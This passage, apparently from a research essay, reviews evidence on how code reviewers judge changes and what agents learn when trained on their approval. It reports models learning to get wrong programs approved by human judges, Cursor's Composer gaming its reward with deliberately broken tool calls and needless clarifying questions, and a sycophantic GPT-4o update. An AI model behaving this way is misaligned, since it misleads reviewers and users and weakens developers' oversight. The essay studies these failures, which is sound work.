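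Describing a change to reviewers could help or hurt their review. Without a description, a reviewer may not know what the change is for, and so may not recognise that it does the wrong thing. But a description also suggests where to stop looking. The delivery repair's description explains the customer's complaint and the corrected comparison. A reviewer who checks the diff against it will find that they agree, and neither mentions invoices. This description is accurate, so the danger of stopping too early exists even without the mismatches between description and code that researchers have found in some agent pull requests. The way a change is described can also sway language models that review code.

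In the absence of an experiment, Pirouzkhah and colleagues provide evidence on which pull request descriptions are associated with acceptance. They collected eight recommended elements from 22 guides to writing descriptions, then used a language model to check for most of them in 80,000 pull requests from 156 GitHub projects. The data end in 2019, before coding agents wrote any of the descriptions. About 55% of the pull requests stated their purpose, 55% explained the code and 16% asked for a particular kind of feedback.

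After adjusting for the size of the change, the author's history with the reviewer and other differences, Pirouzkhah and colleagues found that pull requests had significantly higher odds of being merged if they explained the code (21% higher) or asked for a particular kind of feedback (72% higher). They describe these pull requests as that much "more likely" to be merged, which overstates the difference. If a project merges 70% of pull requests without a given element, the same odds ratios imply that it merges 74% with an explanation and 80% with a request for feedback. Stating the purpose made no detectable difference, although the developers they surveyed considered it important far more often than a request for feedback.

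Together, the elements explained less than 1% of the variation in merge decisions, which agrees with what *Merged, Not Measured* found for agents' performance fixes. The associations also don't show whether reviewers missed more. Pull requests whose authors asked for specific feedback drew more comments and stayed open longer. Their reviewers may have been more thorough than usual, or authors who ask for feedback may be more willing to act on it.

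An agent gains from including an element only if the element itself causes approval. If a request for feedback is just a sign of a cooperative author, copying the wording will not help the agent win approval, so training will not reinforce it. If the request does cause approval, training will reinforce it whether or not the code is correct.

### Comments from an earlier reviewer

On many projects, reviewers can see other reviewers' earlier comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, expected these comments to do harm through availability bias, the tendency to be influenced by whatever comes to mind most easily. A reviewer who has just read about one kind of defect might find more of that kind and overlook others.

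In one experiment, 85 developers each reviewed one of two Java changes. Each change contained three seeded defects, two of one kind and one of another. About half the developers saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two similar defects. The researchers then counted how many developers found the other similar defect and how many found the third.

The comment on the first change was about a method that would crash if another part of the program passed it an empty value. Reviewers seldom look for this defect because they assume that the other part has already checked the value. The comment on the second change was about a corner case in which the program returned a wrong result, which reviewers normally look for.

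| Developers who found the defect | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First change: the other missing-value defect | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change: the wrong-result defect | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change: the other corner-case defect | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change: the missing-value defect | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

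Only the first difference is statistically significant, and it is very large. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of defects they would otherwise not consider, and don't distract them from other defects. The first conclusion is well supported, at least for this defect, but the evidence for the second is weaker. In both changes, developers who saw the comment found the unrelated defect somewhat less often, and in the first change the data are compatible with effects ranging from a 91% reduction in the odds of finding it to a doubling. The researchers argue that these differences would be trivial even in a larger sample, but a fall from 82% to 67% would matter to most teams if it were real.

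Reviewers also judged the comment's influence poorly. Half of those who saw the corner-case comment and found the second corner-case defect said the comment had influenced them extremely, but it made no significant difference to how many people found that defect.

The missing-value result shows that a low detection rate does not always mean a defect is hard to see. Most of the developers could recognise this one once they thought to look for it. Baum and colleagues' delocalised defects seem different, because reviewers who knew to look for functional defects still missed most of the delocalised ones in the large changes.

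### Starting from an AI-written review

A colleague's comment usually concerns one or two points, but an AI reviewer can give people a complete review before they have read any code. Tufano and colleagues compared 72 reviews in which 29 developers, almost all working professionals, read small Java or Python programs. Roughly two thirds to three quarters of the issues seeded in the programs concerned maintainability, and the rest concerned function. In one condition, the developers started without a review. In another, they started from a review by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that correctly identified every seeded issue, which the researchers had written themselves and presented as automatic to imitate a much better tool.

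| | No review provided | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the provided review, on average | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Provided issues that developers kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded issues found, median | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time, median | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |

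GPT-4's review made the final reviews longer but did not help developers find more of the seeded issues. Two outside developers rated the severity of all the issues, and their average rating was lowest for the additional issues GPT-4 raised. In one comment, GPT-4 suggested adding explanations to code that was already fairly clear, but it missed that a function meant to convert numbers to base 16 used base 8.

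The provided review also affected where people looked. Developers without one commented on many different parts of the program, while those who started from a review mostly stayed near the lines it had flagged. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the seeded issues on average, and the final reviews contained about 50%. If developers kept all of GPT-4's correct findings, they added only about one in seven of the seeded issues it had missed, whereas developers without a review found about half of all the seeded issues. The comparison is rough, because it mixes an average with a median and the issues GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too, but it suggests that developers partly replaced their own search with the model's.

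In both conditions with a provided review, developers still searched for issues themselves, adding between four and six to those they kept from the review. The experiment was also small. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a seeded issue was almost exactly zero, but the data are compatible with the review halving or doubling those odds.

Current models would find more of the seeded issues than GPT-4 did. Developers would then catch more of the issues the model can find, as they did with the complete review, but they might be even less inclined to search for the rest. Developers had little sense of any difference, since their average confidence in their reviews was between 3.5 and 3.8 out of 5 in all three conditions. Assisted reviews took longer, though not significantly, probably because developers had to read and check each comment.

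The danger for training is that the human and AI reviewers stop being independent. Suppose each misses 40% of some kind of defect. If they miss them independently, 16% get past both, but if the person looks only where the AI has pointed, close to 40% do. An agent rewarded for the person's approval would then learn mostly from what the AI reviewer misses. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automatic review only after people have submitted their own. That should keep the two reviews independent, but the experiment did not test this.

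### Labels that identify the author

Experiments on author labels show people the same code under different names, so the code cannot explain any difference in how they treat it. Singh and colleagues found no detectable effect of a human or AI label on which revisions people accepted. But an earlier study of 37 students, *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020), found that they reviewed code of the same quality differently depending on its apparent author. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (Alebachew and Brown, 2024) reports that participants in that study were more likely to reject a pull request if its stated author was a woman or an automated program than if he was a man. Some admitted to being harder on code labelled as machine-written and explained that it was too complex, although people had written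 it.

More rejections do not imply better detection, because a suspicious reviewer may reject more code of every kind. A general suspicion of AI would have little effect on what an agent learns unless it made reviewers search the code differently. All the agent's patches carry the same AI label, and if the label lowers their chances of approval equally, it does not change which patches are most likely to be approved.

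Eye-tracking experiments suggest that what reviewers are told about a patch's origin may change how they read it. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) found that review behaviour differed significantly depending on where a patch supposedly came from. According to *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), by Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, reviewers in that experiment shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a patch was automated. This could help them notice that the tests are thin. It could also lead them to trust code because it passes, which would make them more likely to approve defects that the tests don't cover. In the delivery example, reading the new test more closely would only have confirmed that it checks an order of exactly 50 euros.

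Khojah and colleagues studied 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, who reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. All the code came from human-written projects, but labels in some files attributed certain passages to an invented AI tool. Some participants saw these passages with the label and others saw them without it. An eye tracker recorded how long participants' eyes rested on a passage and how far they jumped between rests, since longer jumps suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading.

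People looked longer at labelled passages, especially complex ones. For a passage of 25 lines, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The length of the jumps did not change, so by this measure people read no more thoroughly. But many participants said in interviews that they had reviewed the AI's code more carefully.

It is unclear whether the extra time was useful. The researchers had put faults in the files to make the task realistic, but did not measure who found them. They cite work by Chandrika and others in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults, though finding a fault is itself a reason to keep looking. The label may also have drawn attention for reasons unrelated to AI, because it highlighted the passage and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced it.

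That prompt resembles a pull request description, and 14 of the 32 participants used it in their review. Some treated it as documentation. Others treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth to check that the code did what the prompt asked. The second approach should help reviewers notice code that departs from the prompt, but do little to help them notice what the prompt left out.

Expectations also influenced what people looked for. Twelve participants applied different criteria to labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and checked readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. If this carries over to real reviews, a team that comes to trust its agent may pay less attention to functional defects, and the reward would then penalise those defects less.

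Other labels have changed how people read code without clearly changing their verdicts. In *An Eye for Trust* by Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), 37 students reviewed six patches to a Java program for drawing charts. They spent an average of 449 seconds on patches labelled "high priority" and 406 on those labelled "low priority", and rated the overall quality of the high-priority patches higher. They judged 70% of the high-priority patches correctly and 63% of the low-priority ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Describing the author as a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a more junior one paid $40 affected which parts of the code the students looked at, but had no significant effect on accuracy or acceptance.

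### Telling reviewers what to look for

If reviewers miss some defects because they don't think of them, telling them what to look for should help. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less Is More*, tested this for security with 150 participants, most of them experienced developers. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the change and the vulnerabilities in it.

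This matches the missing-value result of Spadini and colleagues, where a single comment was enough. In both experiments, the reviewers apparently had the knowledge they needed but no reason to apply it. This could also explain part of the pattern at Chromium OS, where reviewers missed most of the faulty input checks but might have found more if asked. A request to focus on security is less likely to help with a defect like the forgotten invoice rule, which lies outside the diff.

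An instruction to reviewers can greatly change an agent's reward for avoiding an error. Suppose a patch's only defect is a missing-value error, and reviewers detect it at the rates that Spadini and colleagues measured. They would approve the patch 88% of the time without a reminder and 38% of the time with one. If they approve every correct patch, avoiding the error would raise the agent's approval rate by 12 percentage points without the reminder and by 62 with it.

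A developer can give such instructions to people it pays to review an agent's work for training, but not to the reviewers behind merges it collects from other people's projects. The instructions also have to name the right defects, and looking for one kind may make reviewers miss another. Assigning different kinds of defect to different reviewers would limit this problem, but each patch would need more reviews.

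## A laboratory study of training a model on human-like judgements of code

In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained a language model on an imitation of how people judge programs, then asked people to judge its programs. The model had 7 billion parameters and is weak by current standards, but most later studies of training on faulty judgements of code have used AI judges instead of people.

### A reward that imitates hurried judges

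The tasks came from APPS, a collection of programming puzzles. Each puzzle has a written problem, a reference solution and an average of 34 tests, which people wrote without a time limit. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its puzzle. They first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an openly available model, to imitate the reference solutions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on about 2,200 puzzles.

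The researchers had too few human verdicts on such programs to train a reward model, the usual next step, so they ran a pilot study to observe how people reached their verdicts. The evaluators often relied on trying out the program. They ran an average of 2.4 simple tests each and used no large numbers or long texts as input. The researchers imitated this habit with a reward of 1 for a program that passed the puzzle's two simplest tests and 0 for any other. They defined the simplest tests as those that the most programs from the initial model passed.

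The training used no human verdicts, and the reward took no account of how the code looked. Still, in terms of the three rewards that Wen and colleagues distinguish, the training reward was closer to human judgement than true correctness was. Its correlation with the judges' later verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between one judge and another (0.63). The correlation for correctness was 0.49.

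The judges were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. The researchers had hired twenty and dismissed those who cheated or worked carelessly in a practice round. Judges had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved its puzzle, and they could write and run tests. They didn't know whether a program came from the model before or after training, and none of them saw the same puzzle twice.

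Judges also stated how confident they were. A correct verdict earned $9 with full confidence and $4 with moderate confidence, a wrong one earned $1 or $2, and "unsure" earned $2. Judges who thought their verdict was probably right would therefore earn the most on average by claiming full confidence, so the confidence ratings mean little, as Wen and colleagues warn. The payments still gave judges a good reason to get the verdict right.

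### More approval without more correct programs

After training, judges approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, while the share of correct programs barely increased.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The approval rate and the judges' error rate rose by almost exactly the same amount. If the share of correct programs stays the same, an additional approval raises the error rate when the program is wrong and lowers it when the program is correct. Practically all of the additional approvals must therefore have gone to wrong programs.

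Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only from puzzles that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase is not due to the trained model failing at different puzzles. With only about 100 such puzzles, sampling error alone means the true increase could be anywhere between about 5 and 32 points.

The small number of judges is a bigger limitation. Nine of the ten made more errors on the trained model's programs, and a test comparing each judge's two error rates gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. A cruder test that counts only how many judges did worse would give about 0.02. The direction of the effect is fairly credible, but ten students from one round of recruitment are too few to estimate how large it would be among other people.

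Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so carelessness does not explain the errors. But both average times are close to the 600-second limit, so many judges probably ran out of time. Some might have found the fault with another ten minutes.

The most useful check is a second model, which Wen and colleagues rewarded for passing all of a puzzle's tests. Judges evaluated its programs on 160 of the 250 puzzles. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had with the two-test reward. Both models had the same kind of training, so the weakness of the two-test reward is the most likely cause of most of the larger increase. Even a perfect reward may cause a small increase because, as with the thousand patches, the errors that remain are harder to find.

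### What changed in the wrong programs

The initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge tried. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a judge tried, but they were not necessarily closer to being right. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 27% of the puzzle's full test set and the initial model's passed 58%, yet the judge recognised only the initial model's program as wrong.

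The wrong programs also became harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that programmers divide a program into, and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code. Wen and colleagues think that judges who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests.

They also noticed that judges often began by scanning for familiar mistakes, such as reading beyond the end of a list, and that the trained model made fewer of these. In one puzzle, a cinema clerk starts with no money and sells 25-rouble tickets to people holding notes of 25, 50 or 100, and the program has to determine whether the clerk can always give change. The initial model's program looked up the notes of the two previous customers without checking that there were any, and the judge rejected it for that line. The trained model's program had no such line and passed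 all five tests the judge wrote, and the judge accepted it although it was wrong.

The reward can directly explain only the first of these changes. It was based only on the results of running the programs, so a tidy program and a tangled one that passed the same tests earned the same reward. Tangled code may have spread because it happened to be common in programs that handle the simple cases, or because nothing in the reward discouraged it. In either case, the model did not learn from any judge's reaction that unreadable code gets approved.

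This makes the loss of readability a poor guide to what training on real approval would do. Reviewers of pull requests comment mostly on maintainability, so an agent that needed their approval would have a reason to keep its code tidy. But the reviewers studied by Singh and colleagues accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, which may create some pressure toward complex code. Nobody has measured which pressure is stronger.

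Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. They adapted a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code under certain conditions. On their own model, it did little better than guessing. The model may have had no internal record of its programs being wrong, which would fit the idea that a model can exploit a blind spot without intending to. But the method may also have been the wrong one, so its failure is weak evidence about intent. Either way, a developer could not rely on this kind of method to detect the problem.

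### Truncated tasks and missing stories

The main criticism comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), who had wanted to build on the experiment. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, also appeared in the 2026 blog post track of the machine learning conference ICLR. They examined the experiment's code and found that training had cut off much of the material the model needed.

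The most serious problems are in the other half of the experiment, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Training raised the false approval rate from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. But the training program gave the model only the first few hundred words of each story and gave the reward models none of it. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the originals, and it classified 86% to 89% of the shortened versions as lacking enough information to settle the question. Because neither the model nor the reward models could tell a right answer from a wrong one, training could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded.

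The critics then repeated the training for the second reward model with the full stories. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. In a further run, they kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The original result therefore depended on the choice of model or instructions as well as on the missing text. The critics did not have the computing budget to find out which of those two choices mattered.

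Chandna and colleagues have milder objections to the programming task. A limit of 384 tokens (words or parts of words) cut off the end of the task description in roughly 30% to 35% of cases, and the same limit applied to the programs. They suggest that a length limit could itself lead a model to write dense code, and that a model that sees only part of a task might add complicated branches for cases it has to guess at. They would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the programming task or repeat any of the human judging.

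The model trained on all the tests probably worked under the same limits. If so, the limits alone cannot explain why false approvals rose so much more with the two-test reward. But they may have made that reward more harmful. When the end of a task description is missing, the model may be unable to write a fully correct program but still able to write one that passes two easy tests. In that case, every program rewarded on that puzzle is wrong. Developers would normally try to avoid this, so the limits probably made the effect larger than it would be in careful training, though nobody has measured by how much.

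In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say the flawed rewards were deliberate and meant to simulate flawed supervision. They point out that they neither instructed the model to deceive nor rewarded it for deceiving. They argue that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that although the leading companies may have enough computing power to avoid it, many others do not. They withheld the stories from one reward model because people with little time cannot check a long article either. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, but grant that intention is a matter of degree and that others might judge it differently.

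The reply also calls the work a "model organism", which in AI research means a model that researchers have given a fault to study it. This is a reasonable use of the experiment, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice and contrasted it with studies that induce misbehaviour on purpose. As Chandna and colleagues note, the original paper also did not mention the missing text. The story half of the experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. The programming half is better evidence, because its central flaw, a reward that checks only simple cases, reproduced a habit the researchers had observed in real judges.

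### Later training studies

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the human judging, or to have trained a newer model on code and then measured how well people judge its programs. The closest later work uses AI judges, automated tests or mathematics.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and learn to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou prevented the model from reasoning at length so that it would often be wrong. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. As in Wen and colleagues' comparison, training the model on the true answers instead did not inflate its judgements.

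Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers after it. A Llama model accepted 48% before the training and 57% afterwards, and a Gemma model went from 76% to 92%. A panel of three judges that had to agree still accepted 55%. Zhou did not test this with people, but if they behaved similarly, a second reviewer would catch fewer of a trained agent's faults than the first reviewer's record suggests.

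A judge told to recompute the answer while looking at the proposed one accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted about 1%. Seeing the proposed answer had apparently anchored its judgement. A human reviewer could likewise write down what a change should do before reading the diff, though comparing a program with expectations is much harder than comparing two numbers.

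Zhou also shows that acceptance can exceed accuracy by no more than the share of answers that are wrong. For a model that is right 84% of the time, the gap can be at most 16 points, and in the experiment that came closest to this limit, it was 9 points. For code, Zhou measured a small model's judgements of its own programs but did not train a model. About 30% of the programs were correct, and the model accepted roughly 45% of the wrong ones. An AI judge that reads code without running it therefore makes many false approvals that training can exploit.

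Some changes that fool an AI judge would not fool a person for long. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) regenerated programs from two published models, one trained on test results and the other on an AI judge's scores. Both models produced many programs that were not valid code and could not run, yet the AI scores stayed high. The ordinary automated checks on a pull request would stop such programs before a reviewer had to. This exploitation of the training signal is the less harmful kind because it does not fool people.

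Weak automated tests did less harm in Zhang's experiment, where training mostly preserved existing errors, than in Wen and colleagues' experiment. In two further families of models, 45% and 63% of the rewarded programs that failed Zhang's stronger tests were actually wrong. Zhang used smaller models and the weak tests that came with the tasks, whereas Wen and colleagues picked the two easiest tests out of an average of 34. Choosing the easiest tests lets more wrong programs earn the reward, which may be why the errors in Wen and colleagues' model changed more.

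Training can also make a model's work easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), researchers rewarded a model for correct solutions that another model could verify, and had people judge the solutions under time pressure. As this training went on, people judged the solutions more accurately and in less time. By the end, the solutions were as easy for people to judge as the initial model's and much more often correct. The people were not reviewing code, and a follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), leaves testing with people to future work. But the result shows that optimising a model for a judge need not make its output harder to judge, if the reward also depends on correctness.

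It is not known whether a reward for readability would have the same benefit for code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, found no well-documented study that used a reward model to train a model to write readable or maintainable code and then measured the result independently. It also warns that reward models tend to give longer outputs higher scores, and that length affects most measures of code quality. An agent might therefore raise its readability score by adding comments and extra lines without making the program clearer.

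### From puzzles to pull requests

The students' work differed from code review in ways that could make the effect in real reviews smaller or larger. They read complete programs for puzzles they had never seen, while a reviewer reads a diff in a project she usually knows. Her knowledge should help her catch faults that conflict with the rest of the project, such as the forgotten invoice rule, if she thinks to look there. She can also question the author, whereas the students could only give a verdict. Wen and colleagues note that people who give more detailed feedback might be harder to mislead.

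On the other hand, the students only had to decide whether the program was correct, and they earned more when they got it right. A reviewer has other aims too, and may approve without running anything. In a pull request, the author often writes the tests, so an agent can influence which cases anyone tries. The students chose their own test cases, and the trained model's programs passed them only because people tend to choose similar simple cases.

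The model's low accuracy is another reason not to apply the study's numbers to current agents. Chandna and colleagues measured the initial model at 35% correct, and an agent that is often wrong gains the most from false approvals. Current agents solve most puzzles of this kind, but people also give them much harder work, where their error rate may again be high.

The experiment is good evidence that training on a reward that misses the same errors as the judges can increase false approvals without improving the code, even when the judges try hard. It is weaker evidence that ordinary training on approval does this, because the reward did not include any reviewer's approval and the truncated tasks may have enlarged the effect.

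The critics, Chandna and colleagues, call it clearly true that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive for a model to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from their users. But they think feedback from users differs importantly from the verdicts of paid annotators, which the experiment was meant to represent. A reviewer who merges an agent's pull request is in some ways closer to a user, since she wants the code to work and may have to repair it later. She has more at stake than the students had, but she also has other work to do, and nobody sets aside ten minutes for her to test each program.

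## A deployed coding agent trained on user responses

Cursor has trained two of its models on the responses of people using them for their own work. It has published an account of each model's training, and one account describes how the model learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work.

### Accepted suggestions

The earlier model is Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit as she types and shows it as a suggestion. She accepts it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of data on what people accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If people would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

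0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of being accepted. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and any further suggestions that follow it.

The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that people accepted was 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if people used to accept 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, the new model would show 790 in the same situations and people would accept about 303, while rejections would fall from 700 to 487. The acceptance rate rose mainly because the model learned to withhold suggestions that people would have rejected, so programmers get fewer useless interruptions, as Cursor intended.

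### A new version every five hours

In 2026 Cursor described using the same approach for Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Live responses supplement Composer's main training, which *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, with a reward based on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered. Simulations reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well, although Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes work out that its environment is fake. Simulating the programmer is much harder, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

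To train Composer on live responses, Cursor records what users do in the editor after the model responds. It collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the users' behaviour into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust the model. It then runs the new version on a set of tests. If the results are not significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version, and users' responses to it become the data for the next round. The cycle takes about five hours.

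The speed keeps the data relevant because users are responding to the version Cursor is about to adjust, or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps, the kind of decline Gao and colleagues measured. Cursor also needs rules for turning users' behaviour into a score, because a user who keeps an edit or writes an annoyed reply has not given one.

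The tests before each release don't depend on what users notice. They include CursorBench, a collection of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. If training on user responses suddenly made the code much worse, the benchmark would probably reveal it. A slow decline would be harder to see. If each version lost a tenth of a percentage point, the change would be too small to distinguish from chance, but the loss would add up to about half a point a day. Cursor would notice this only by comparing new versions with much older ones.

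### Gains for Composer 1.5

Cursor measured the results for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product at the same time. Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%.

If Cursor assigned users at random, this comparison is good evidence that the training caused the changes. The size and reliability of the changes are harder to judge, because Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. They also don't say how long an edit had to survive to count as persisting. If the 2.28% is a relative increase and, for example, 80% of edits persisted before, about 82% would have persisted afterwards.

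The edits may have persisted more often because more of them were correct, because Composer attempted fewer risky edits, or because users found its mistakes harder to see. Any of these would probably reduce complaints as well. The faster responses could also account for some of that drop, since people who wait less may be less irritated. The figures don't include a measure of correctness, so they can't be used to separate these explanations.

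### Broken tool calls and clarifying questions

Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer learned to exploit the reward. One involved tool calls, the formatted requests an agent uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, presumably because the call looked like a technical fault. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

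Suppose success scores 1 and failure −1. On a task that Composer completes 30% of the time, a real attempt scores −0.4 on average, whereas a broken call gets no score because the example is discarded. Discarding an example doesn't reinforce it, but the habit probably spread because training kept making Composer's other responses to hard tasks less likely, so broken calls became more likely. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls "deliberately", but this mechanism doesn't require intention. They fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

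In the other case, Composer learned to respond to risky tasks with a clarifying question instead of an edit, because part of the reward depended on its edits and code it never wrote could not be penalised. Some of these questions were presumably useful, since real requests are often vague. The median CursorBench task description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks that Cursor's research team examined. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited anything, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised. It has not published the details of the change.

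A reward of zero for doing nothing made sense for Tab, because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. The same incentive to hold back was harmful in Composer, where the user has asked for work and a needless question delays it.

The questions could also have raised the persistence figure. If 90% of edits persist on 80 routine requests and 40% persist on 20 hard ones, the overall rate is 80%. If Composer asks a question instead of editing on ten of the hard requests, it makes 90 edits, of which 76 persist, so the rate rises to 84% even though its code is no better. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether they ran their A/B test before or after they corrected the habit.

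In both cases, Composer avoided a bad judgement without disguising bad code. A broken tool call produces no work to approve, and a question contains no edit whose faults a user could overlook. Composer exploited the way Cursor recorded feedback, which in Wen and colleagues' terms is a gap between the training signal and human judgement. The two cases show that a deployed agent can find such gaps, but they are not evidence that it learns to write defects people miss.

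Broken calls and a falling number of edits are easy to count in a company's records, but they don't rule out that Composer learned to write code with less noticeable defects. If it had, its edits would have persisted more often and users would have complained less, so Cursor would have recorded an improvement.

### Whether real users are hard to fool

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. They say a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition, and that each attempted hack exposes a flaw they can fix.

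This is convincing for failures that users notice. A programmer will object to code that crashes or changes the wrong page, and the agent has no published answer key to exploit. Users also differ in their projects and habits, so a trick that works on one may fail on another. Their responses are also noisy enough that Jackson and colleagues need large batches of data to see any progress. An agent may therefore be slow to learn from a small advantage that arises only occasionally.

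The argument is much weaker for defects that users don't notice. Suppose a programmer asks Composer to fix the free-delivery rule, and it corrects the website but not the invoice program. She places a test order for 50 euros, sees free delivery and keeps the edit. Composer currently receives most of its feedback within an hour, while the first complaint about an invoice might arrive weeks later. Unless Cursor waits for delayed signals such as reverts, the reward measures what the programmer believes she got. Jackson and colleagues' "by definition" claim holds only if that matches what she wants.

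Cursor's own cases also suggest that users did little to expose the cheating. Monitoring revealed the clarifying questions, and Jackson and colleagues don't describe any user complaints about them. Cheating in simulations can also be caught. For Composer 2.5, Cursor created tasks by deleting a feature from a program and rewarding the model for rebuilding it so that it passed the feature's tests. As the model improved, it found unexpected shortcuts, such as recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, which Cursor also detected through monitoring. In these examples, catching the cheating seems to have depended more on whether the developer was looking for odd behaviour than on whether the users were real.

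Cursor expects Composer to take on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often to judge a finished result. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer. It would be more like reviewing a pull request and would give some faults time to appear. However, users would have more code to judge at once, and Baum and colleagues' reviewers found a smaller share of the defects in large changes. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. Such a version could learn a team's conventions, but if everyone on the team tends to overlook the same kind of defect, fewer outsiders would be there to object to it.

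### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In a better-known case outside programming, real users rewarded the wrong behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

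The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations before release, although none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

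Composer's users presumably disliked broken tool calls, whereas many of ChatGPT's users liked the flattery. A reviewer's blind spot would also produce positive feedback for behaviour that the developer would reject on closer inspection, so the GPT-4o case is the closer parallel. It also partly supports Cursor's argument, because OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and by Sunday user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. But unlike flattery, which people can see in the conversation once they look for it, a forgotten invoice rule is not visible in the edit. Developers can test code, though, so a coding company need not rely on users' impressions.

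### What companies disclose

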